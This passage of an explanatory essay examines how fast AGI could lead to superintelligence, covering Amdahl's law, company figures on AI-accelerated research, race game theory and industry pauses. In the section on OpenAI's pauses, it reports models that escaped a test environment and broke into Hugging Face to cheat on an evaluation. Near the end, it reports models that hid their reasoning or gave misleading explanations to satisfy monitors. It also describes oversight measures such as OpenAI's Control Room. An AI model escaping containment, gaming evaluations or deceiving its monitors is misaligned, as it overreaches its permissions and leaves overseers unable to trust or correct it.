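Software research also involves waiting, however. Chan and colleagues note that large training runs can take three months or more. With one new generation every three months, the 49 generations that Chalmers's argument needs at a steady 10% gain per generation would take about 12 years. Developers could avoid some of this delay by improving the same model repeatedly after its main training run, or by making training more efficient, but how far this can go is unclear.

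Physical delays also make the strictest definition of superintelligence harder to meet. Under Google DeepMind's standard, the AI has only about a year, so it can't finish in time if a problem requires watching patients for five years, however intelligent it is.

### Why adoption might take decades

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect progress to be slow for a different reason. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will take decades to transform the economy and society, because people adopted earlier technologies slowly and unevenly. According to Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2025), they compare AI to electricity, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. A hospital might take an afternoon to buy a program that reads scans, but then take years to get approval, change its procedures and decide who is responsible for mistakes.

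They have since explained their argument in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. According to daily.dev, the guide explains that access to an AI tool can be instant while learning to make real use of it still takes a long time. They also find it hard to reach a middle ground with the *AI 2027* view, because the two sides disagree about how technology changes society.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that superintelligence is a coherent idea. *AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes capability from power and argues that power comes from using tools, not from raw intelligence. If so, the fair comparison is between AI and people who use AI. This is a reasonable criticism of Google DeepMind's definition, which compares AI with human experts limited to the technology of 2010. An AI could beat those experts and still have little advantage over people with good AI tools. But a system either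 has the capability in that definition or lacks it, so the criticism bears more on what superintelligence could do to the world than on whether anyone could build it.

Slow adoption in the rest of the economy also doesn't necessarily slow research inside AI companies. As Chan and colleagues point out, a company can use a better model for its own research almost immediately. It doesn't have to wait for hospitals or courts to adopt the model. Slow adoption could still limit the supply of chips if disappointing sales made investors less willing to pay for them. But a company could build superintelligence while most of the economy looked much as it does now, so people who want to prevent superintelligence can't count on slow adoption to do it.

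Narayanan and Kapoor don't seem to rule out AGI either. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, interprets Narayanan's comments as allowing for gradual progress to AGI, or something very like it, over the next few decades. The post argues that, if so, "normal" is the wrong word.

### Do four routes make superintelligence nearly certain?

People who expect superintelligence "by one route or another" rely on what Forethought calls a "strongest link" argument, in which only one of several possible routes has to work. This differs from a case where every input is essential and one shortage stops everything.

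If each of the four routes has a 50% chance of leading to superintelligence, and the routes are independent, the chance that all four fail is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. The chance that at least one works is therefore about 94%.

Now suppose there is a 30% chance that a shared obstacle blocks all four routes. If each route still has a 50% chance of working overall, its chance when the obstacle is absent must be about 71%, since 0.7 × 0.71 is about 0.5. The chance that at least one route works is then 0.7 × (1 − 0.29⁴), or about 70%.

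| Number of routes | Independent | With a 30% chance of a shared obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 64% |
| 4 | 94% | 70% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 70% |

When routes share an obstacle, most of the benefit comes from adding a second route, and no number of routes can raise the chance above 70%. All these percentages are invented, but they illustrate why counting routes isn't enough.

Having four routes helps against several of the technical obstacles, because each of these leaves at least one route open. A company that runs short of training text can still copy a model it already has. If today's methods reach a limit, researchers may still find new ones. If research gets harder too quickly for recursive self-improvement to accelerate, human engineers can still build bigger models.

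A shortage of computing power would affect all four routes, because even a new method needs chips to test and run it. But existing chips would remain, and they may already be enough to run a million copies of an AGI, so a shortage is more likely to slow every route than to block them all. The difficulty of judging superhuman work is more likely to limit every route, at least if superintelligence has to be superhuman at virtually everything. Governments could also block every route by restricting AI.

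The case is weaker for a *fast* step to superintelligence. A route with a 50% chance of working eventually has a smaller chance of working within three years of AGI. If that chance is 15%, four independent routes give a 48% chance that at least one works in time. If there is also a 30% chance that one obstacle blocks all four, and each route's overall chance is still 15%, the combined chance falls to 43%. That is nearly three times the chance from a single route, but still below 50%. The number of routes is a good reason to doubt that any one technical problem would keep AI at the human level, but a much weaker reason to expect superintelligence soon after AGI.

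## What AI companies have measured so far

The chance of a fast step to superintelligence depends heavily on how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic argued in June 2026, in *When AI builds itself*, that public benchmarks can't reveal this, so the evidence has to come from inside the companies. Several of them have now published figures, which measure three different things:

- the share of the work that AI does
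- how much more researchers get done with AI
- how much faster the models improve.

In the autumn of 2026, Claude was writing more than 90% of Anthropic's code, staff guessed that AI made them about 12 times as productive, and the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had a year earlier. A high figure for one of these measures doesn't imply high figures for the others.

### What Amdahl's law implies

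Amdahl's law, named after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl, gives the speed-up of a whole process when only part of it gets faster. Suppose AI takes over a share *f* of the work and does it *s* times as fast as people, while people do the rest at their usual pace. Then:

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f/s)

This rule is behind Thorstad's point that automating nine-tenths of a process makes it at most ten times as fast. Reaching that limit would require the AI to do its share instantly. If AI does 90 days' worth of a 100-day project in nine days and people need ten days for the rest, the project takes 19 days, which is only 5.3 times as fast.

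| Share of the work that AI takes over | AI is ten times as fast | AI takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.3 times | 1.35 times |
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 100 times |

Raising the share of tasks AI can do from 90% to 99% increases the maximum speed-up tenfold, as much as going from zero to 90%. A modest speed-up today is therefore a poor guide to what would happen if AI learned to do the last few tasks.

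The share in the formula is the share of time the work used to take, not the share of code. If writing code took up 40% of a researcher's week, an AI that wrote all of it instantly would make the researcher at most 1.7 times as fast. Anthropic has run into this limit. Human code review became the constraint as Claude wrote more, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

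### How much of the work AI does

Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports figures from Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public. Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026, and in the third quarter, the average amount of code per engineer per day was more than 45 times the 2024 level. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) notes that the filing doesn't define a "contribution", which could be a single line or a large set of changes.

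Anthropic reported that code per engineer in the second quarter was eight times the 2024 level, according to The Decoder. It rose more than fivefold by the next quarter, but the engineers are very unlikely to have become five times as useful over one summer.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has tried to estimate what the eightfold figure implies about the speed of research. A commenter on his post noted that if engineers used to spend half their time on things other than code, and each piece of code still needs as much of that other work, faster coding can at most double their output of code. An eightfold increase, let alone a 45-fold one, means something else has changed. Engineers may be asking for code they wouldn't previously have thought worth writing, such as a quick tool for a single experiment. That code is useful, but probably less useful per line than what they would have written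 anyway. Kwa's colleagues at METR don't all accept the assumptions behind his estimate.

Anthropic has also tried to measure research as a whole. In September, its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index that rates work on a scale devised by Epoch AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

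Anthropic applied the scale to internal records, including messages on the workplace chat service Slack. It found that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude at least collaborated with people in more than 90% of the work, and none of the work reached AL5. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of letting AI evaluate AI's work. A consistent bias in the ratings would affect the 26% figure more than the rise since February.

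By Amdahl's law, an AI that fully automated 26% of the work would make the whole at most 1.35 times as fast. The real effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the other work, or smaller, because people still have to supervise the part it leads.

In November, in a second report, *Research acceleration*, OpenAI estimated how often agents succeed at the tasks its researchers give them. Agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models. Some of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate.

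These agents still need a lot of help. OpenAI's first report, *Research acceleration* (September 2026), found that people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. Agents also did very little high-level planning.

People still supply most of the important ideas, although that may be starting to change. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports that researchers who worked on the main training stage of GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credited people with every central idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One researcher's idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change.

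At Google DeepMind, AI wrote more than 75% of production code, but people still had to edit about 88% of code changes, according to the iXBT article *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026). The share of changes that staff handed entirely to an agent rose from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September.

### How much more researchers get done

The figure of 12 times comes from informal Slack polls of Anthropic staff who used its most capable internal model. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and one person's gain doesn't translate into the same gain for a company. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey in May for its sample size and question framing, and because METR's own research had found that people answer such questions inaccurately.

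OpenAI asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their coding agents. The median answer was 40% of their team's members or, in a separate question, 30% of the team's computing power.

If six people with agents are as good as ten without them, each person gets about 1.7 times as much done. The gain to the whole team is smaller, because research also depends on chips. In the simplest model with a σ of 1, where output = people^a × chips^(1−a), the two answers imply:

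0.6^a = 0.7^(1−a), so a ≈ 0.41

Losing 40% of the people would then cut output to 0.6^0.41, or 81% of its former level. If the agents exactly make up for that loss, they raise output by about 23%. This is a rough calculation from two medians, and the researchers may have misjudged the value of their agents, but the result is far below 12 times.

Researchers do value the agents. In another OpenAI survey, 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather work with the latest internal model than with a mid-career human engineer plus a model from 2024.

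Studies of programmers outside the AI companies also find that gains shrink between the code and the finished product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed changes to the code) per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. This is good evidence that AI can increase output without an obvious loss of quality. But when managers set a target for output, some of the increase may come from people choosing work that is easy to count.

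Demirer, Musolff and Yang also measured later stages. They found in 2026 that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, while software releases rose by only 30% and downloads did not rise to match. Before a company can release software, people have to decide what it should do, test it and fix it, and AI had apparently sped up those steps much less.

For AI research, the weak growth in downloads matters less than the weak growth in releases, because AI companies can use their own discoveries without waiting for customers.

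### Whether the models are improving faster

The best evidence on this comes from METR, which spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. In November it published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its main estimate, quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Accounting for other uncertainties, METR thinks the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.

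OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published similar comparisons. The OpenAI figures appear in the iXBT article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

| Company | What the comparison covers | Recent pace relative to the earlier one |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its models since October 2025, against its models from March 2024 to October 2025 | 1.9 times |
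| Google DeepMind | Its models since April 2026, against its earlier models | 1.3 times (0.118 points a month against 0.091) |
| OpenAI | Its models since August 2025, against Epoch AI's trend for the best models from any company | 1.2 times (16.4 points a year against 14) |

The rows cover different tests and periods, so they can't be used to rank the companies. OpenAI's comparison is particularly hard to interpret because it measures one company's internal models against an industry-wide trend.

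METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI but considers this number very uncertain. On the simplest reading, Anthropic would have sped up to about 1.2 times its old pace without the extra help from AI.

The result calls for caution because the index consists of tasks that are easy to check, and AI improves most on such tasks. The result also depends on a few recent models that Anthropic has not released, which raised the estimate from about 1.7, the figure Anthropic had published with its Haiku 5.5 model, to 1.9. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concedes that, from the public models alone, one could argue for a single jump at Claude Mythos and no other change in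 pace, but thinks that argument fails once the unreleased models are included.

Epoch AI found that progress across the industry had already sped up by 90% in April 2024, roughly when companies began to build models that reason at length before they answer. AI systems were not yet doing much research then, so a new training method can evidently have as large an effect as the one METR found at Anthropic. This effect can then level off. According to Epoch AI, the best models have improved at a steady 14 points a year since September 2024.

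Outsiders can't check METR's reasoning properly, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that this evidence was commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. That is a reasonable concern, but removing the evidence leaves the public relying on METR's judgment. McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and said it is hard to tell exactly how much AI is speeding up the research.

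By contrast, Google DeepMind found no significant overall acceleration of its own AI research, according to its October safety report on the model Gemini 4 Argon. It based this largely on a survey of 12 senior staff, and also measured progress on 92 tests. The 30% increase in the table is not statistically significant, so chance could easily explain it. The pace may still have risen, since about half a year of data may be too little to detect a real increase of that size. Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to greater investment and computing power.

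At the end of November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the Financial Times that advances in recursive self-improvement were a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief*. This doesn't have to conflict with the October report. Kavukcuoglu may have been thinking of later models, such as Gemini 4 Neon, which came out in November, and AI can help build every new model without making the company's progress measurably faster. The October report is still the better evidence for the size of the effect, because it contains measurements.

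### What else companies could track

Before most of these figures came out, *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposed 14 metrics for companies, governments and outside researchers to track. They cover the pace of progress and oversight, meaning whether people still understand and control the research.

| Metric | What it would measure |
|---|---|
| AI research tests | How well AI does tasks such as reproducing a paper or choosing which idea to test |
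| Comparisons with people | How AI alone, people alone and mixed teams perform on the same tasks |
| Oversight drills | How often a company catches an AI that it has told to sabotage research |
| Misalignment tests | How prone models are to deception, sabotage or cheating |
| Compute efficiency | How much less computing power a given level of performance needs each year |
| Staff surveys | How researchers use AI and how much they think it helps |
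| High-stakes decisions | What part AI plays in choices such as which large model to train |
| Researchers' time | How many hours people spend on each kind of work, including checking AI |
| Defects | What share of AI-made code and analysis turns out to be faulty |
| Subversion incidents | How often AI really tries to undermine research or hide misbehaviour |
| Headcount | How many researchers there are, and how widely their performance varies |
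| Use of computing power | How companies divide their chips among different research activities |
| Capital share | What proportion of research spending goes to computing power |
| Permissions | What AI may do without human approval |

Chan and colleagues recommend using the metrics together because each has weaknesses. They treat a fall in the number of researchers as a sign of automation, but a fast-growing company can hire people and automate their work at the same time. Anthropic's total staff grew from 940 at the end of 2024 to 5,300 in September 2026, but its spending suggests automation. In April 2026, the value of its own use of Claude, at the prices customers pay, overtook its monthly staff costs, excluding shares.

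Of the 14 metrics, compute efficiency probably bears most directly on an intelligence explosion, because it measures the software improvements that drive the feedback loop. Records of how researchers spend their time would also be very useful. If researchers spent most of their week checking AI's work, for example, Amdahl's law would limit the gains from making the AI faster.

Companies can't tell from any of this when to slow down. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) criticises the proposal for not defining how much automation is too much. The paper also argues that companies should check whether their staff still understand the research, something Anthropic's published metrics don't measure.

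### What would make an explosion look more or less likely

A doubled pace doesn't show that an explosion has begun, because a feedback loop that is too weak to explode can also double the pace. Suppose each 1% improvement in software helps researchers to find a further 0.5%. That 0.5% leads to another 0.25%, and so on:

1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + … = 2

With a feedback of 0.5, progress eventually runs twice as fast as it would without the loop, and then stops accelerating. With a feedback of 0.9, it would eventually run 10 times as fast, and at 1 or above the speedup would have no limit. At Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of about 0.6, progress would eventually run 2.5 times as fast, which is within METR's range for Anthropic.

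The most useful sign is therefore whether the pace of improvement keeps rising. If Anthropic's models were improving at three times the old pace by mid-2027 and six times by the end of that year, without faster growth in computing power, an intelligence explosion would look much more likely. If the pace stayed at about twice the old one while the models became far more capable, that would suggest the feedback loop was levelling off.

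Anthropic's acceleration could be partly due to the company's own good ideas or luck, so evidence from other companies matters too. A clear acceleration at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, measured with the same tests and against each company's own past, would make this explanation less plausible. The case for an explosion would also be stronger if agents began to supply central ideas regularly, or if some research reached AL5.

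The case would weaken if code output kept rising sharply while the models improved no faster than before, as has roughly happened at Google DeepMind, or if there were evidence that a shortage of chips was holding research back. OpenAI's researchers would give up a larger share of their colleagues than of their computing power, which suggests that chips may already be the scarcer input. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would prevent further progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months, but it isn't confident in this conclusion and changed its view several times during the assessment.

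OpenAI says it reached its goal of an automated "research intern" by September 2026, and it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Staff at the three companies who spoke to the consultancy Gladstone AI for an October report expected full recursive self-improvement within 3 to 12 months. Davidson and Houlden's middle estimate is that full automation would at first make software progress eight times as fast. If AI systems take over all the research and progress hardly speeds up, that estimate will have been badly wrong and the case for a software explosion much weaker.

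## Why stopping at AGI is argued to be difficult

Even if AGI makes superintelligence technically easy, people will still have to approve the budgets, supply the electricity and start the training runs. The claim that superintelligence is hard to avoid is therefore partly a prediction that the people who could stop won't stop, or at least won't do so on their own.

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI research. The signatories include Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who have more power to slow down than almost anyone. Danny Sawyer of Google signed despite doubting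 that deliberate pacing would do more good than harm, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

### What a company gives up by stopping

A company that has just built AGI already has most of what it needs to build a more capable system. It can train a larger model on the same chips, with the same engineers and help from the AGI. By contrast, a country with a nuclear power station still needs other facilities before it can make a bomb. Because the AI company could start the next day, stopping takes a deliberate decision to use its equipment for something else.

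A company that pauses training can use the chips to serve customers instead. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that demand for OpenAI's Astra models was so high in September 2026 that the company temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. When a company is that short of chips, a short pause costs less than it seems to, because the company can serve more customers. A long pause is much more expensive, because customers can move to a rival's better model and investors have paid for growth. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and xAI had raised $20 billion, while the heads of both companies backed a slower pace.

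OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2* (2025) allows the company to relax its safety requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed.

Falling costs make it harder for the leading companies to prevent superintelligence by agreeing among themselves to stop at AGI. Suppose the first superintelligence would cost $100 billion to build, and that this cost fell fourfold a year, the cautious rate that Genewein and colleagues give for today's AI work. It would cost about $1.6 billion after three years and about $100 million after five, which thousands of companies could afford. But the leading companies' research and spending drive much of the fall in costs, so costs would probably fall more slowly if those companies stopped.

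The political scientist Allan Dafoe, now at Google DeepMind, has argued more generally that competition pushes societies to adopt powerful technologies. A society can refuse one, but those that do tend to lose ground, economically or militarily, to those that accept it. The technology then spreads even if most people would have preferred to do without it. This explains a lot of history, but it depends on the adopters doing well. If the first group to build superintelligence lost control of it, adopting it would have been no advantage.

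### A race that neither side wants

A simple game shows how two developers can end up in a race that both would prefer to avoid. A and B could be companies or countries. Each has AGI and must decide whether to hold back or race to superintelligence. The numbers are invented, higher is better, and A's score comes first:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
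| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both developers prefer mutual restraint, which gives them 3 each, to a race, which gives them 1 each. But if B holds back, A gets 4 instead of 3 by racing, and if B races, A gets 1 instead of 0 by racing too. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does. B is in the same position, so both race. Promising to hold back wouldn't help, because each side would gain by breaking its promise. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

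President Trump described something close to these payoffs in September 2026. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* quotes him as saying "Whoever wins super intelligence wins" and predicting that there would probably be no second place. (Trump had just ordered the US government to use "super intelligence" as its name for AI in general.) On the same day, the heads of six companies signed an accord with Trump on internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary, so it doesn't remove anyone's reason to race.

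In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Amodei still wants to slow development down. The earlier *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) proposes that companies in democratic countries agree on limits to the pace of AI progress, and notes that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support.

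### If the winner loses too

The first game assumes that the winner can control what it has built. The physicist Max Tegmark disputes this in his October 2024 essay *The Hopium Wars*. He criticizes a strategy that Amodei and others call the "entente", in which an alliance of democracies races ahead, gains military superiority and then offers other countries a share of the benefits. Tegmark argues that this would make China race as well, and that both sides would neglect safety in order to win. The winner of an arms race is better off than the loser, but Tegmark calls this contest a "suicide race" because both sides lose as soon as either one builds an AGI that nobody can control.

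To put this into the game, suppose that any race carries a 10% chance that the winner loses control, which scores −20 for both sides. If A races alone, its average score is now 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × (−20), or 1.6. The table becomes:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | −2, 1.6 |
| **A races** | 1.6, −2 | −1.1, −1.1 |

If B holds back, A now does best by holding back too, because 3 is better than 1.6. If B races, A still does better by racing, because −1.1 is better than −2. Each side now prefers mutual restraint to racing alone, so its only reason to race is fear that the other side will.

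Mutual restraint is now stable if each side trusts the other enough. If the chance of losing control is *p*, A should hold back when it thinks the chance that B will also hold back is greater than (1 − p) ÷ 23p.

| Chance that the winner loses control | How likely B must be to hold back |
|---|---|
| below about 4% | A races however likely it is |
| 5% | 83% |
| 10% | 39% |
| 20% | 17% |

Agreeing on the danger therefore matters almost as much as trusting each other. If A thinks the chance of losing control is 20% and B thinks it is 2%, B will race despite A's caution.

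Tegmark's essay borrows a line from the film *WarGames*, that the only winning move is not to play. One reader replies that the winning move is agreement, which is quite different. The reader is right about the second game, because A does worse by staying out alone. The objection fails if a second racer makes the race much more dangerous. If B racing alone has a 10% chance of disaster and two racers have more than about a 14% chance, A should stay out even when B races. Given Tegmark's point about neglecting safety, the increase could be that large, but nobody has measured it.

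Another reader thinks the real disagreement is over whether losing control of AI is worse than permanent authoritarian rule. Suppose the risk of disaster is 10%. If falling behind scores 0, A needs to be 39% sure that B will hold back. If it scores −10, because the winner might impose such rule, A needs to be 88% sure. Two people who agree about the dangers of AI can therefore still disagree about racing, because they differ about how bad it would be to lose.

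In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang expect governments to see losing the AI race as a terrible outcome. They recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials might accept a 10% or greater risk of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind. By contrast, when Manhattan Project scientists feared that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk at three in a million.

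### If each side can see what the other is doing

In the first game, where the winner keeps control, A and B might agree to hold back. If A then cheats and B notices in time to catch up, both end up racing and A gets 1 instead of 4. If *c* is the chance that B notices in time, A's average score from cheating is 4 − 3c. When *c* is above one-third, this is less than the 3 A gets from keeping the agreement. Inspectors could therefore miss almost two-thirds of violations, and A would still do worse on average by cheating.

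However, B has to notice in time. If superintelligence would take ten years of open construction, B could discover the project in year six and still respond. If it would take six months in an existing data centre, even a short delay in discovering it could leave B too late to respond. A fast step from AGI to superintelligence therefore makes agreements harder to keep and leaves less time to negotiate them.

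Some ways of cheating on an agreement to stop at AGI would be much easier to detect than others. In his talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025), Aaron Scher of MIRI points out that one Nvidia H100 chip uses about as much electricity as an average home, so a data centre with 50,000 of them uses as much as a town. New chips are also easy to track, because roughly three factories make the most advanced ones. Small clusters of chips are harder to find, and Scher concedes that a ban on research into better algorithms would be very hard to check. As algorithms improve, more of the dangerous work could be done undetected.

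Hendrycks and colleagues think that voluntary pauses fail because, without a way to check, each side would suspect the other of working in secret and carry on. Armed forces also want some of the abilities that a pause would forbid, such as hacking. Hendrycks and colleagues instead expect states to deter each other by threatening sabotage, an arrangement they call **Mutual Assured AI Malfunction**. A state that feared a rival's project could begin by spying on it, then secretly damage its training runs, then openly launch cyberattacks on its data centres or power stations, and finally bomb them. Putting a data centre deep underground would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, and would still leave it vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff.

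In the game, a country gains little from racing if a rival sabotages its data centre. If Hendrycks and colleagues are right that this threat already exists, countries may be less free to race than they appear. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat to delay superintelligence, but not to prevent it for decades.

But sabotage also depends on detecting the project in time, and it could start a war if the target misread it. And states don't always attack when they feel threatened. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, but it didn't, and China tested a bomb in 1964.

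### After the AI takes over the research

ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence, thinks the chance to stop may disappear when AI companies hand much of their research to AI systems. In *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI* (2025), its comments to the US government, it argues that companies intend to do this as soon as the systems are capable of the work. Human researchers would then quickly lose relevance, and "no country or company will be in control of what happens next".

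This is too strong as a claim about machinery, since people would still own the chips and could switch them off. OpenAI now has a system called Control Room that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room*. Every research job needs permission from Control Room to run a model, and no model can produce anything while Control Room is down.

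The argument that progress would be too fast to stop is more convincing as a claim about judgment, because someone has to notice a reason to stop. METR's assessment of Anthropic took 11 weeks. If software efficiency doubled every 11 days, which is Davidson and Houlden's middle estimate for the first doubling after full automation, it would double seven times during an 11-week review. Software would then be 128 times as efficient at the end of the review as at the start.

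The handover of research to AI is also likely to be gradual. Claude was already leading about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research by August, and managers can't tell from that share when to stop. A gradual handover gives them more warning, but on any given day they can reasonably argue that stopping the next day would do just as well.

### What OpenAI's pauses held back

The strongest evidence that companies can hold back comes from OpenAI. In July 2026, two of its models escaped from a test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. OpenAI also found early signs that a different model, Astra, might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework. In August, it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it planned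 to release. It kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold while continuing smaller ones, and said the new security measures had caused "great cost and delays". According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), this was the first time OpenAI had paused any development for safety reasons.

OpenAI paused although its main rival, Anthropic, didn't. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic had said days earlier that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. In the first game, a company that pauses when its rival doesn't is making a mistake. OpenAI may have had a different payoff in mind, since an accident would have hurt the company itself, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more OpenAI researchers would have left without a pause.

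By September 11, OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, was discussing a joint pause with rival companies. Later that month, a configuration error gave one of OpenAI's research models limited internet access, and the company stopped training its most capable models for a second time. It resumed on October 1 with the models cut off from the internet. During this pause it also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent at completing its tasks. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

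These pauses show that a leading company can briefly stop expensive work while its competitors continue. Together they lasted less than a month, and OpenAI started again once it had better safeguards. A decision to stop at AGI would have to last for years, even after the company had fixed whatever worried it. Freedman expected market pressure and the difficulty of checking a model's goals to determine how long such efforts last.

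Holding back a release is a much smaller decision than holding back development. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, less than two months after it shelved GPT-6.1. A company can also keep a model from customers while its own researchers use it to build the next one. Some of the evidence that Anthropic's models are improving faster comes from models it hasn't released. Withholding a model reduces the company's income, and so its money for chips, but it may do little to slow the feedback loop.

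In late November, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted whether their companies could safely release their most powerful models. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* says staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use and whether to train new ones at all. Some thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted training to stop. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI*, some models had hidden their reasoning or given misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them.

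Keeping such models inside the company would protect the public from misuse, but it could make a race harder for outsiders to see. They can test a released model, but they know only what the company tells them about an unreleased one. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

A check before a company uses a model internally does more to restrain development than a check before release. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says a model must now pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to strengthen its security, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*.

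Competition can encourage restraint. When new employees chose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies then take much more interest in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top" and admits that it works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that when Anthropic races to superintelligence to set an example, others copy the racing as well. Recruits can reward a company for better safeguards, but it is harder to see how they would reward one for giving up superintelligence while its rivals went on.

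### Technologies that countries have agreed to limit

Countries have restrained themselves before, even with rivals they distrusted. In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty to limit their defences against ballistic missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that such defences could have upset the balance that kept either side from striking first. The treaty lasted 30 years, until the United States withdrew in 2002.

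Both governments could check on each other by satellite, because missile defences are large and stand in the open. Big data centres are just as visible, but a satellite image can't show whether one is training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. The two governments also owned the weapons themselves, whereas several private companies build most AI.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is closer to a limit on AI in that respect, since it restricted a product of private industry. Countries agreed to phase out CFCs, which were used in refrigerators and spray cans and were destroying the ozone layer. Scher puts the market for CFCs at around $10 billion at the time. Companies now invest nearly $1 trillion a year in AI, about a hundred times as much, so a limit on AI would face far more resistance.

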